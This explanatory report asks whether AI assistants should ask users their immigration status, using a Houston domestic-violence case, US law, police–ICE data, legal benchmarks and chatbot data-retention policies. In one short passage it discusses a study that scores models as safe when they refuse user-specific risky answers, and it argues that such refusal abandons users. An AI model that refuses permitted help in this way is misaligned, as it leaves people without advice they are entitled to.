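# Should an AI assistant ask about a user's immigration status?

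## What are the three approaches, and what counts as an immigration status?

An immigration status is a person's legal position in a country they live in or visit, such as citizen, permanent resident, visa holder or asylum applicant. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini receive some questions whose right answer depends on the user's status, often from people who do not mention it. The assistant can ask for the status, estimate it from what else it knows about the user, or write an answer that covers several statuses. Most of the evidence on how these choices turn out comes from the United States, and much of it concerns police, hospitals and courts, because few researchers have tested AI assistants on this choice directly.

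People bring such questions to chatbots. Lind (2026), in *The Throughline*, a column for the New York immigrant newsroom Documented, cites a survey in which 42% of Americans use chatbots to search for information. Illinois News Connection's *AI Helps Close the Spanish Legal Information Gap in IL* (2026) reports that immigration is the most-searched topic on the Spanish-language site of Illinois Legal Aid Online, a nonprofit. The nonprofit's director says traffic is falling as people turn to ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries.

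A user in Houston might write, in Spanish, "My partner hits me. What happens if I call the police?" The message doesn't mention immigration status.

Many people in Houston could have sent it. The city lies mostly in Harris County, whose unauthorised immigrant population is second only to Los Angeles County's, according to Axios' *Harris County among top areas for unauthorized immigrants* (2025). The worry behind the question also has a basis. The Marshall Project (2025), a nonprofit newsroom, relates the account of a woman who reported her abuser in June 2025. She said a Houston officer warned her that the police had contacted Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports people, and that she risked deportation if she filed a report in person. ProPublica's *These Women Were Trying to Escape Domestic Abuse. ICE Detained Them Instead* describes similar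 cases in Michigan. But Houston police recorded only 17 direct transfers to ICE from July to September 2026, according to FOX 26's *HPD reports 17 transfers to ICE* (2026).

### Asking, inferring and answering conditionally

Asking directly means the assistant asks the user about their immigration status, before or after it answers. In the Houston case, it might tell the user to call 911 if they are in danger now, and then write: "Are you a citizen, do you have a green card or a visa, or are you without papers? It affects what I would tell you about the police." It would then give the useful part of its answer only after the user replied.

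Inferring means that the assistant estimates a status the user has not stated, from language, name, place, worries or earlier chats, and shapes its answer accordingly. It might guess from the user's Spanish, city and fear of the police that they are undocumented (living in the country without current legal permission), and open with the risk that officers contact ICE. It might instead assume the user is a citizen and explain police reports and protective orders without mentioning immigration. The second reply looks neutral but also rests on an estimate.

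A conditional answer sets out what holds for everyone and then what differs by status, so the user can find the part that applies without disclosing their status. The assistant would write that anyone in danger can call 911, whatever their status. It would add that a citizen cannot be deported for calling, while a person without legal permission, or with an old deportation order, faces some risk of contact with ICE and may also qualify for protections meant for crime victims.

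Researchers who study ambiguous requests have examined approaches similar to all three. A clarifying question asks for missing information that would change the answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models, which power AI assistants, can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask a clarifying question when they have to answer it. Many choose one interpretation without saying so. Models were even less likely to ask when given retrieved documents. Most of the examples have little to do with domestic violence (one concerns the Spanish for "flower of the dead"), so the paper describes a general tendency and doesn't establish how models respond to a frightened user.

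*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses a method similar to the conditional answer. Its prompt has a model list up to five interpretations of a request, with an answer to each, and requires that different interpretations lead to meaningfully different answers. Applied to immigration status, that requirement would keep an assistant from listing every visa category, because two statuses would need separate treatment only where the advice for them differs. The fit is imperfect because the Houston question is clear, and the assistant is instead missing a fact about the person asking.

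An assistant can also infer the user's status and say that it is making an assumption. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) includes a reply from GPT-5.5 to a user who had shouted "I resign" at a manager and wanted to know whether it counted. The user hadn't given a location, and the reply began "Assuming you're in California", which at least lets someone in Ohio see the mistake and correct it. The same approach would work for immigration status, though "assuming you are undocumented" is harder to read about yourself than a wrong guess about which state you live in.

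The approaches combine easily. An assistant can give a conditional answer and then invite the user to say more, or use the city and the language to decide which part of a conditional answer comes first. Sometimes the advice depends on a narrower point, the deciding fact, such as whether the abuser is a US citizen. The assistant can then ask about that fact alone, which a user may be willing to answer even if they would not describe their own status.

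### From citizen to undocumented

A question like "Are you here legally?" assumes two possible answers. American law has many more, and several of them overlap.

Citizens have the most secure status, whether they were born in the country or naturalised, meaning they became citizens after arriving as foreigners. The government cannot lawfully deport them. A permanent resident, or "green card" holder, may live and work in the country indefinitely but is still a foreign national and can lose that right after committing certain crimes. A visa holder may stay for a limited time and a specific purpose, such as a degree, a particular job or a visit. Some visas depend on a spouse's visa. If the Houston user is married to the violent partner, the user's right to be in the country may depend on that partner.

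The government has promised other people that it will not deport them for now. Temporary Protected Status (TPS), which Congress created in 1990, covers people already in the United States whose home countries are unsafe because of war, disaster or another crisis. The government grants it for six to 18 months at a time and can extend it, according to Hennen's *Second Trump administration has ended Temporary Protected Status for most immigrants* (2026). Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a 2012 programme, protects some people who arrived before they turned 16 and have lived in the country since June 2007; they must renew every two years. Neither programme leads to permanent residence. Forum Together's *Temporary Immigration Statuses* reports that, as of early 2026, the courts were looking to end DACA work permits for residents of Texas alone. If they did, a DACA holder in Houston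 could keep protection from deportation but lose the right to work.

An asylum applicant has asked the United States for protection from persecution. Federal law lets applicants stay while they pursue the claim and makes them eligible for a work permit after 180 days. People can apply however they arrived, so someone who committed a misdemeanour by crossing the border without permission may still be legally allowed to stay while waiting for a decision.

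That leaves people with no current permission. Some overstayed a visa and others entered without permission. Both would answer "no" to "Are you here legally?", but the difference can affect them for decades. For example, according to *Mapping the Undocumented & Temporary Status Populations*, by the advocacy group FWD.us, a person who entered without permission cannot gain status through a citizen spouse without first leaving the country, which triggers a three- or ten-year bar on returning. Someone who overstayed a visa does not usually face that obstacle.

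Organisations disagree about who counts as unauthorised. Migration Policy Institute's *Following Years of High Border Arrivals* puts the unauthorised population at 15.8 million in mid-2024, including people with TPS, DACA, a pending asylum claim or humanitarian parole, which is a temporary permission to enter. At most 6.3 million people, or 40% of the total, held some such protection, and the true number was probably much lower because one person can hold several. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* defends the same way of counting on the ground that the government can revoke these protections, sometimes quickly. Forum Together objects that a person with a lawful temporary status is not in the country in violation of the law. The demographers are measuring how precarious a person's position is, while Forum Together is describing what the law permits today. An assistant that used the population estimates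 to guess a user's status, and read "unauthorised" as "undocumented", would group people who hold valid work permits with people who have no papers of any kind.

A person's status can also change. Seventeen countries had a TPS designation in January 2025, and the Trump administration has since ended it, or moved to end it, for 13 of them. Hennen puts the number affected at about 1 million of the 1.3 million people who had TPS. The Migration Policy Institute's *Millions of Previously Protected U.S. Immigrants Have Been Exposed to Deportation* (2026) estimates that as many as 2.5 million people have lost protection once parole and other programmes are included, although courts may yet reverse some of the terminations. A user who truthfully told an assistant last year that they had TPS may now be undocumented.

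Sometimes the status that matters is someone else's, not the user's. Pew Research Center estimates that about 12 million citizens and legal immigrants share a household with at least one unauthorised immigrant. The Houston user could be a citizen by birth who lives with their mother and is asking because of her status.

### When users do not know their own status

All this makes status hard to report accurately. Some people are citizens and do not know it. A child with a green card who lives in the United States in the custody of a parent becomes a citizen automatically if that parent naturalises before the child turns 18. The family does not have to apply, and it receives no certificate unless it requests one. Years later that person may tell an assistant, in good faith, that they have a green card. People born abroad to an American parent can make a similar mistake.

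Errors could also go in the other direction. "I have papers" can mean a green card, a work permit that comes with a pending claim, or a TPS document that has since lapsed. "I have asylum" can mean that a judge granted it or that the person has only applied. Some users will also deliberately misstate their status because they do not trust the chat or think a safer status will get them a fuller answer. How often any of this happens with AI assistants is unknown.

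In Houston, a woman named Perdomo, who had come from Honduras in 2018, called 911 about a car fire on a freeway. Officers checked her identification, found an ICE warrant for a deportation order and handcuffed her, then released her after learning from ICE that the warrant was invalid, according to KPRC's *Cleveland grandmother faced deportation after calling 911 for a car fire* (2025). Perdomo told FOX 26 that she had been sure her status was in order (*Honduran woman detained by Houston police due to ICE error*), but the two stations disagree on what that status was. FOX 26 reported that she had won asylum. KPRC, citing her lawyer, reported that she had missed a court date because of domestic violence, received an automatic deportation order, and asked a judge to close the case while she waited for a U visa, which is for victims of certain crimes. The difference matters because a person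 who has won asylum can apply for permanent residence after a year, while a person in the situation KPRC described does not yet have the visa. Since two newsrooms reported different statuses for the same woman, an assistant that asks about status should expect to learn what the user believes, which may not match the government's file.

A conditional answer also relies on users knowing their status, because they have to pick out the part that applies to them. A user who is wrong about their status will pick the wrong part.

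### What there is to weigh

Four considerations bear on the choice: tailoring, disclosure, alarm and mislabelling.

Tailoring is how closely the advice fits the person. It provides the strongest case for knowing the user's status, because people cannot be relied on to volunteer what matters. Lind gives the example that asylum applicants must generally apply within a year of arriving. Someone who has never heard of this rule has no reason to mention when they arrived. Escher and colleagues ran 23 chatbots through scenarios drawn from 65 court cases about unlicensed legal advice, and had practising lawyers read a sample of the transcripts. In the immigration conversations, the chatbots failed to gather enough about users' situations and goals, then gave muddled options, including steps that would make a migrant more visible to the officials who deport people. Only one immigration lawyer took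 part, and read ten conversations, so this finding is more an informed professional judgment than a measurement. Knowing the facts may not be enough, either. Lind reports that the testing firm Vals AI found even the best model's answers to immigration scenarios incomplete in the vast majority of cases, and particularly weak at applying the law to a client's facts.

Disclosure means the user stating their status in the chat, and the record this leaves. The lawyer who wanted chatbots to gather more facts also objected to one that asked about an overstayed visa, arrests and past removals, because chatbots are not bound by a professional duty of confidentiality. Escher and colleagues searched the other transcripts and found six more models that asked whether the user or a relative had been deported before. These chatbots requested some of the most sensitive facts a migrant has without learning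 enough to give good advice.

Alarm is the chance that a question about status frightens or offends the user, who may then leave before reading anything useful. The Houston user has just asked whether it is safe to talk to the police. If the assistant immediately asks about their immigration status, they could hear the question they fear from an officer, or take it as the first sign that someone understands the problem.

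Mislabelling, which means treating a user as having a status they do not have, can harm both undocumented users and citizens. If the assistant assumes an undocumented user is a citizen, the user may call the police without hearing about a risk they would have wanted to plan for. If it assumes a citizen is undocumented, fear of a danger they do not face may keep them from calling, and they may stay with a violent partner. Foreign birth is weak evidence of status on its own, because 51% of the 50 million immigrants in the United States are naturalised citizens, according to Immigration Research Initiative.

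## What changes in the answer when the assistant knows the user's status?

Much of a good reply to the Houston user does not depend on immigration status. Anyone in danger can call 911, and hospitals must treat emergencies whatever the patient's status. A Texas court can grant a citizen or noncitizen a protective order, which forbids an abuser to approach or contact the victim, and the victim pays no filing fee. Shelters and domestic violence hotlines also help people of any status. The assistant can also suggest practical steps, such as photographing injuries and keeping identity documents where the partner cannot reach them.

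These services are open to everyone, but using them is riskier for some people. Federal guidelines used to keep immigration agents from making most arrests at shelters and hospitals. The Trump administration rescinded them on Inauguration Day in 2025, and agents have since made arrests outside specialised domestic violence courts, ProPublica reports. An undocumented user has the same right to a protective order as a citizen, but may want to ask before going to the hearing whether the judge will hold it by video.

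### From a 911 call to ICE

When a Houston police encounter leads to ICE, it is usually through a database check. Officers check names in the National Crime Information Center, which police across the country use to find arrest warrants and missing persons. The federal government has added immigration warrants for 700,000 people to it, according to KSAT's *Houston police worked with ICE on at least 103 occasions since April* (2026). ICE issues these warrants itself, without a judge. When a name matches, the officer can call ICE. Texas bans cities from adopting policies that "materially limit" immigration enforcement, but it lets officers decide whether to call ICE, according to Austin's police chief in KUT's *Austin Police will change policy on ICE cooperation* (2026). Under Texas law, officers may ask victims and witnesses about their status only if they need the answer to investigate the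 crime or to tell the person about visas for victims.

Houston repeatedly changed its rules on how police handle immigration warrants in 2026. In March the mayor and police chief told officers who met someone with an immigration warrant to wait 30 minutes for ICE. The city council ended that practice in April, but backed down after the governor threatened to withdraw $110 million in public safety grants. Officers may now "wait a reasonable amount of time", according to Houston Public Media's *ICE detained a man in Houston after he reported a shooting* (2026).

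The council kept a requirement for quarterly reports. The first, which KSAT describes, covers 103 encounters from April to June. Officers held 59 of the people for an average of 39 minutes before releasing them at the scene, and ICE took 19. ABC13 Houston's *34 calls for service led to HPD contacting federal immigration authorities* (2026) reports that most encounters began with traffic stops, accidents or investigations, but 34 began with calls for service, and six of those ended with someone in ICE custody. The police data do not show whether the people taken into custody after those calls were callers, suspects or bystanders.

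Six cases in three months is few for a city of more than two million people, but it is an undercount, because ICE sometimes arrives without a call from the police. On August 9, 2026, Juan Francisco Monroy Turuy called 911 about a man firing a gun in a Home Depot car park. Houston officers left to arrest the suspect, and when they brought him back for Monroy to identify, federal agents were already detaining Monroy. The police said they had not contacted ICE. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said that witnessing a crime does not exempt anyone from immigration enforcement, according to FOX 26's *Man detained by ICE after reporting Houston Home Depot shooting*.

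All 103 people in the first report were already in the database. The Houston user's risk at the door therefore depends most directly on whether ICE has a warrant out for them, which overlaps only partly with being undocumented. A person who overstayed a visa and never came to ICE's attention may not be in the database, so an assistant that knew only that they were undocumented could exaggerate their risk. A person with a pending asylum application, who would truthfully say they are allowed to stay, may be in the database because of a hearing they missed years ago. An assistant that knew only about the application could understate that person's risk.

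Many more people enter ICE custody through the county jail than directly from Houston police. The Harris County Sheriff's Office said in October that it had transferred more than 4,000 people from its jail to ICE in 2026, according to FOX 26's *What ICE agreements mean for county jails across Texas* (2026). Houston police made 36 direct transfers between April and September. On November 17 the sheriff signed an agreement under 287(g), a federal programme that gives local officers some immigration powers. Under the version Harris County chose, trained deputies serve ICE's warrants on people already in the jail.

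Police sometimes mistake the victim for the abuser, and the victim can then end up in that jail. In much of the country, the law or department policy encourages or requires officers to make an arrest when they have probable cause for domestic violence. ProPublica reported on Leya, a Cuban woman whose boyfriend had punched her in Florida. She called 911 and hung up when the operator answered. Later, in Michigan, police arrested her after she grabbed his arm during an argument, and local officials handed her to ICE, although no criminal case against her went ahead. Nobody has a full count of such cases. Because they happen, an assistant talking to a non-citizen should probably say less about an officer phoning ICE and more about the risk of a mistaken arrest. It could suggest showing the officer any injuries, asking for an interpreter instead of letting the partner translate, and seeing an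 immigration lawyer before accepting any plea.

### Protections that turn on the abuser's status

Calling the police can also help a victim gain legal status, because domestic violence is among the crimes that can qualify someone for a U visa. The applicant must have suffered substantial abuse, must help the authorities investigate or prosecute, and needs a signed certificate from the police, a prosecutor or another official. Congress limits these visas to 10,000 victims a year, so the wait lasts years. A T visa is for victims of human trafficking, so it would matter here only if, for example, the partner were also forcing the user to work.

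Until a 2025 directive dropped the requirement, ICE officers had to check whether someone was applying for one of these visas before deporting them. Human Rights Watch's *US Court Rules to Protect Immigrant Domestic Violence Survivors* (2026) describes how a federal court in California suspended the directive on May 20, 2026. The judge certified three nationwide classes of applicants and ordered the government to let three deported plaintiffs return, according to El Diario NY's *Corte bloquea temporalmente arrestos y deportaciones de inmigrantes sobrevivientes de abuso* (2026). One of them, Carmen F., had reported her husband, whom the government later deported. ICE then detained her and her young son at a scheduled appointment and deported them despite her U visa application, and her husband was waiting at the airport when they arrived.

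The government has appealed the May order. Even if the order survives, it covers people who have already applied, and the Houston user is still deciding whether to call. If ICE detained the user, they could still apply in practice. According to NIPNLG's *Federal Court Blocks Trump-Vance Policy Denying Detained Immigrants Access to Legal Protections* (2026), a court in Washington suspended a policy in October under which the government had stopped fingerprinting detained applicants. Under that policy, the government could deny an application because it lacked fingerprints. The ruling does not release anyone from detention or grant anyone a visa, according to Financial Express' *US court blocks Trump govt’s policy restricting detained immigrants*.

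The Violence Against Women Act (VAWA), a 1994 law that also protects men, offers a different route. An abused spouse of a US citizen or green card holder can ask for legal status without the abuser's help or knowledge. So can abused children of citizens and green card holders, and parents abused by an adult citizen son or daughter. This self-petition requires no police report or court testimony, as a law firm explains in Davis Vanguard's *Surviving Abuse Wasn’t Enough. Now They Have to Prove It* (2026). An abused spouse can still file for two years after a divorce if the abuse was connected to the divorce.

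Whether the user can self-petition depends on whether she is married to her partner and on his immigration status. Leya's boyfriend was a permanent resident. If they had been married, she could have filed a self-petition without contacting the police. As his girlfriend she could not, and would have needed something like the U visa, which requires cooperation with the authorities. Two undocumented women in Houston with the same injuries could therefore need nearly opposite advice about whether their legal position depends on a police report. The assistant could tell their cases apart by asking "Are you married to him, and is he a citizen or a green card holder?", but not by asking about the women's own status, since both are undocumented.

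Abusers often threaten to call ICE on their victims. Section 1367 of Title 8 of the US Code forbids federal immigration officials to find a victim deportable using only information from an abusive spouse or, in a U visa case, from the person who committed the crime. With some exceptions, it also forbids them to disclose information about a victim's VAWA, U or T application. An assistant can tell a user that the abuser's word alone should not be enough to deport them. It should add that the law does not stop ICE from acting on information it finds elsewhere, such as an old deportation order, and that it binds federal agencies but not the Houston police.

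### The Houston answer for each status

A citizen can ignore most of this, but their partner's status may still matter. A domestic violence conviction or a violation of a protective order can make a non-citizen deportable, even one with a green card. Some victims would welcome the partner's deportation, but others depend on his income or share children with him, and would want to know about the risk before calling the police.

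A permanent resident runs little risk from making the call, but could lose their green card if they are mistakenly arrested and then plead guilty. If they received the card through a marriage that was less than two years old at the time, it is conditional, and the couple must normally apply together to make it permanent. An abused spouse can apply alone, but someone who does not know this may stay with a violent partner because they think they need the partner's signature.

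Someone who holds a visa as the spouse of a temporary worker can lose permission to stay by divorcing. If the worker is abusive, the spouse cannot use the VAWA self-petition, because the worker is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. The spouse can still apply for a U visa.

Users with TPS, DACA or a pending asylum claim have some protection for now. They need to know whether it is still in force and whether an old removal order could appear when an officer checks their name. Undocumented users have the most to fear from ICE, but they also stand to gain the most from the U visa and VAWA, so a reply that covered only the danger would omit options that could change their lives.

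### Other requests

Domestic violence combines several areas of law, and status affects nearly all of them. Other everyday questions divide more cleanly.

| Request | How much status matters | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Should I plead guilty to this charge?" | A great deal | A plea that costs a citizen a fine can make a non-citizen deportable, so a defence lawyer must warn the client of the risk. |
| "Can I fly home for a funeral?" | A great deal | A citizen needs a passport. A DACA holder needs permission in advance. An undocumented person may be unable to return for years. |
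| "Can I get food benefits?" | A great deal | Congress limits the federal food programme to citizens and certain groups of immigrants, and removed refugees and people with asylum in 2025. |
| "How do I register to vote?" | A great deal | Only citizens can vote in federal elections. A non-citizen who registers can face prosecution and deportation. |
| "My boss hasn't paid me." | Hardly at all | Minimum wage and overtime laws cover work already done, whatever the worker's status. |
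| "My landlord won't fix the heating." | Hardly at all | The duty to repair comes from the lease and state law. |

Questions about voting are easy to get wrong because the usual answer is a link to a registration form. The stakes for non-citizens rose in 2026, when ICE planned to question people in nine states about their voter status. *Split Full 9th Circ. Backs Block On ICE Voter Fraud Probe* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court kept that plan on hold in October. The assistant doesn't need the user's status here, because it can just say that only citizens may register. In the last two rows, status matters mainly if the employer or landlord threatens to call ICE, and the assistant can address that threat when the user mentions it.

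### Where the user lives

Location can change the advice as much as status does, and a person reveals very little by naming their city. An assistant needs the city anyway to suggest a shelter.

Section 87 of the German Residence Act requires public bodies to inform the immigration authorities without delay when they learn through their work that a foreigner is in the country without the required permit. The law exempts schools but not the police, so an undocumented victim who goes to the police risks being reported. The police must also investigate the victim, because living in Germany without a permit is a criminal offence. An assistant should still tell an undocumented woman in Berlin to call the police if her life is in danger. For anything less urgent, it should send her first to a charity-run advice centre, which has no duty to report her.

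Dutch police follow a policy called "free in, free out", which lets an undocumented victim enter a station, report a crime and leave without being arrested for being undocumented. If an assistant gave an undocumented woman in Amsterdam the same warning it would give one in Berlin, it could talk her out of a report she could have made safely. The policy protects victims and witnesses, not suspects, so a mistaken arrest would still be a problem. It also doesn't give anyone permission to stay in the country.

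Similar differences exist within Texas. Tarrant County, which includes Fort Worth, uses the 287(g) "Task Force" model, which lets trained officers use limited immigration powers during routine police work, according to CBS News' *Dallas County sheriff signs ICE agreement ahead of state deadline* (2026). In Harris County, the powers apply only once someone reaches the jail. A state law required sheriffs who run jails to sign some kind of agreement by December 1, 2026, but it doesn't apply to city forces such as Houston's, according to FOX 26's *Texas sheriffs face Dec. 1 ICE agreement deadline* (2026). A victim's risk could therefore depend on the county and on whether a city officer or a sheriff's deputy answers the call. ICE lists 2,817 agreements in 38 states, 2,052 of them under the Task Force model.

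### What models do with facts about the user

A well-informed adviser could use a user's status in these ways, but an AI model might not. Experiments in other fields suggest that background about the user can greatly improve a model's advice.

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) calls a response "user-specific unsafe" if it is safe for the general population but creates a risk for a particular group of users. "Call the police and give them your full name" fits the definition well. The paper counts a model as safe if it recognises such a response and refuses to give it. Refusing makes sense when the request itself is dangerous for the user, but it would leave the Houston user without help. They need the same advice with the relevant warning.

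Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, measured how much safer a model's answers are when it knows the user's background. Their benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios from seven sensitive areas of life, each with and without the user's background. Across six models, adding the background raised safety scores by 43.2% on average.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tested eight leading models that read both images and text, and found the same pattern. Models that knew nothing about the user scored only about 1 to 1.5, close to the minimum, on tailoring advice to the person and on explaining why a risk applied to them. They tended to fall back on phrases like "consult a professional". They scored somewhat higher, about 2 to 2.5, on judging how serious a visible hazard was. Scores rose on every measure once the models had the user's background. Some of that gain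 follows from the design, since a model can hardly tailor advice to someone it knows nothing about. The more useful result for immigration questions is that no model reliably worked out a user's hidden vulnerability from the picture and the conversation alone.

These experiments give the model a full background, which real users rarely supply. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) tested something closer to an ordinary chat. The researchers asked three leading models questions about health and money, then had the answers rated both by evaluators who knew the user's circumstances and by evaluators who did not. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 5 out of 7 when the evaluators did not know the circumstances and about 3 when they did. Adding one, three or five facts about the user to the prompt did not close the gap, and five was chosen as the most that an ordinary person would be likely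 to volunteer. A user who mentions only a few facts may therefore benefit much less than the PENGUIN figure implies.

None of these studies used immigration status as the missing fact. They also covered subjects in which the models were fairly reliable on the general rules and mainly lacked details about the person. In immigration law, the models are often unreliable on the rules themselves.

### How well models know immigration law

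Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, the 2026 test whose results Lind reported, is the closest measure available. Experts in immigration law wrote 262 questions for seven types of user, including international students, employers and DACA recipients. Each model talks with a simulated person over several turns, so it can ask for facts before it advises. A rubric written by experts lists what a good response must contain.

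As of late October 2026, the best of 25 models, Claude Fable 5.1, met 75.4% of the rubric items on average, but it met every item on only 26.3% of the 262 questions (about 69). The weakest model averaged 55.7%. In a companion test on household finances, about 95% of the items that models failed were pieces of advice they had left out or given only in part, according to Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*. If immigration answers fail in the same way, users will seldom notice, because a person who does not know about the VAWA self-petition cannot tell that it is missing. Lind observes that users cannot detect a gap from the confident tone of most chatbots.

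The test's rubrics include items for finding out the facts, and models earned credit on those items by asking follow-up questions. But the models that asked more did not score higher overall, because their legal guidance was no better. Every model was better at explaining the general rules than at applying them to the particular user. This compares different models, so it cannot show what one model would gain from learning one more fact. But it weakens the assumption that an assistant that asks for a user's status will then give better advice.

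Models did by far the worst on recent law, meeting 7.3% of rubric items on rules from 2025 and 2026, compared with 64.0% on established law. Web search helped, but the best model with search still met only 43.1% of the recent items. Without search, the combined answers of all 25 models covered only about 29%, so no single model is simply better informed than the rest on new rules.

For the Houston user, the advice that applies to everyone (on 911, protective orders and emergency care) rests mostly on old law. Most of what depends on status has changed within the past two years, including ICE's treatment of visa applicants, the court orders against it, the evidence rules for VAWA, Houston's instructions to its officers and the sheriff's new agreement. The more an answer depends on the user's status, the more it relies on rules that models tend to lack information about. Some of those rules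 change within hours. Just after the government asked the Supreme Court to block the return of TPS for Venezuelans, an appeals court issued its own temporary stay, according to UCLA School of Law's *Trump Administration Asks Supreme Court to Block Reinstatement of TPS Protections*.

For every model, the two lowest-scoring groups of questions were those from the "Fragile or Temporary Status" persona, which includes people with DACA and TPS, and those from university advisers. The best model met 63.9% of the items for the persona's questions. People with insecure status take a real risk by disclosing it, and they would get less in return than an employer asking about a work visa.

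For many of them, the most valuable thing an assistant can do is name a local lawyer or legal aid office. Models are not good at that either. In a separate Vals AI evaluation of civil legal problems, 23 models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*. To do better, a model would need the user's city but not their immigration status.

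Suppose the Houston user did tell the assistant about being undocumented and having a husband who is a US citizen. A current model would very probably mention the VAWA self-petition, which has existed since 1994. It would be less likely to mention that in December 2025 the government began to demand firmer proof that the couple had lived together and married in good faith. In The Lens' *New immigration rules require almost-unattainable evidence for many abuse survivors* (2026), a Michigan lawyer describes a woman whose husband had choked her. She submitted her marriage certificate, photographs, and statements from witnesses, including one who had known the couple for three decades. In March 2026 the government refused her petition, saying she had not proved the marriage was genuine. A user who knew about the new standard could copy the lease, joint bills and bank statements before leaving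 home.

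## What can happen to an immigration status typed into a chat?

Suppose the assistant asks, and the Houston user types "I have no papers." The reply may improve, though perhaps not by much, because models are unreliable on recent immigration law. The company also then has a record of the sentence. Its staff may be able to read it, as may an investigator with a warrant, or the violent partner if he looks through the user's phone.

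### From the chat window to the company's servers

ChatGPT saves an immigration status with the rest of the chat, which stays in the user's account until they delete it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A deleted chat disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The exceptions are chats OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons and text it has already de-identified, or disconnected from the user's account. De-identification does little to protect someone who typed their name and workplace in the same message.

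Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* set out different periods for Claude and Gemini.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Stays until the user deletes it | User can delete it at any time | 18 months, unless the user picks another period |
| After the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to three years if a human reviewer has seen it |
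| Longer periods | Security or legal reasons | Up to five years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to two years if safety systems flag the chat | Security, fraud prevention or legal reasons |
| Private mode | Up to 30 days, no training | No training | 72 hours, no training |

Google's three-year period applies because people read some of the chats. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so the reviewed copy remains when the user deletes the original. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may read chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user who asks for support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. Both companies ask people not to enter confidential or sensitive information they would not want a reviewer to see, so an assistant that asks about immigration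 status is inviting users to ignore that advice.

Training is the more common use. Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* describes a comparison of six American companies' privacy policies. All six companies, including these three, trained on users' chats by default. A user can switch training off in ChatGPT, but OpenAI still keeps the saved chats in the account.

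A temporary chat in ChatGPT does not appear in the history, create memories or contribute to training, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. It can still use what ChatGPT already remembers about the user, unless they select "Unpersonalized" before the first message, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. The Houston user will probably have opened an ordinary chat, so if the assistant asks about status, they would have to start again in a temporary chat to answer more privately.

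Courts can also override a company's deletion periods. In 2025 a judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that these included deleted and temporary chats, and that some users were angry to find out. People who deleted a chat in the first weeks, before the order was widely known, had no reason to expect OpenAI would keep it. The obligation to keep new chats ended after a few months.

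### What the assistant remembers

Memory features store facts from one chat and use them in later ones. ChatGPT might save the Houston user's sentence as a note such as "User is undocumented" and use it months later, when the user asks about a job or a flight. The user then doesn't have to disclose their status again, but the note can mislead the assistant if their status changes and the note isn't updated.

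Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the note ChatGPT saved from it. A user who wants their immigration status removed has to delete both, along with any file or connected email that contains it, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT may also use remembered details when it writes a web search query. OpenAI's examples are location and dietary preferences, but an immigration status could in principle end up in a query too. Google tells users that Gemini may personalise its answers with sensitive information from earlier chats.

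Two studies have examined what ChatGPT saves about real people. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their own data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and donated it. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each memory using the law's definitions. It found personal data, such as names and details of people's economic or social identity, in 28% of the memories, and data from the "special categories" that the GDPR protects more strictly, such as health and religion, in 7%. These percentages are approximate, because when two of the researchers labelled 100 memories by hand, they agreed with the model only 74% of the time on average.

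Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the memories. ChatGPT saved the rest unprompted, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive facts unless the user asked. A memory that recorded someone's immigration status would normally fall within the 28% but not the 7%, because the GDPR's special categories do not include immigration status.

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella looked for immigration status in ChatGPT's memories of its users. Of about 1,200 donated ChatGPT histories, 766 contained memories, and Garimella had GPT-5 label all 12,112 of them. It put 84 memories (0.7%), belonging to 46 people, in a "highly sensitive" group that covers immigration status, domestic violence, addiction, trauma and several other subjects. Garimella does not count immigration status separately and describes the work as a first pass that took a few hours.

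The donors came from India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere, and most of them probably never mentioned their immigration status to ChatGPT. The 0.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to what happens when an undocumented person types theirs. Measuring that would require researchers to enter the sentence in many test accounts and count how often a memory appears.

Garimella also found 703 memories, from more than a quarter of the users, that identified someone else, such as a spouse or child. If the Houston user is a citizen asking because their mother is undocumented, ChatGPT could save the mother's status in the user's account. She would have no way to see or delete it, and might never learn it was there.

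### Warrants and subpoenas

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, governs how American investigators obtain records from online services. They generally need a search warrant to get the content of a message, which a judge issues if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. They can get basic account details, such as a name and email address, with a subpoena, a written demand that many agencies can issue without going to a judge.

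Congress passed the law decades before assistants such as ChatGPT existed, but Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that both the user's prompts and the model's replies count as content. For more than 20 years, courts have accepted that what passes between a person and a website is an electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as content. The federal government seems to treat prompts to AI assistants the same way, since the FBI got a warrant before it obtained a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's assistant.

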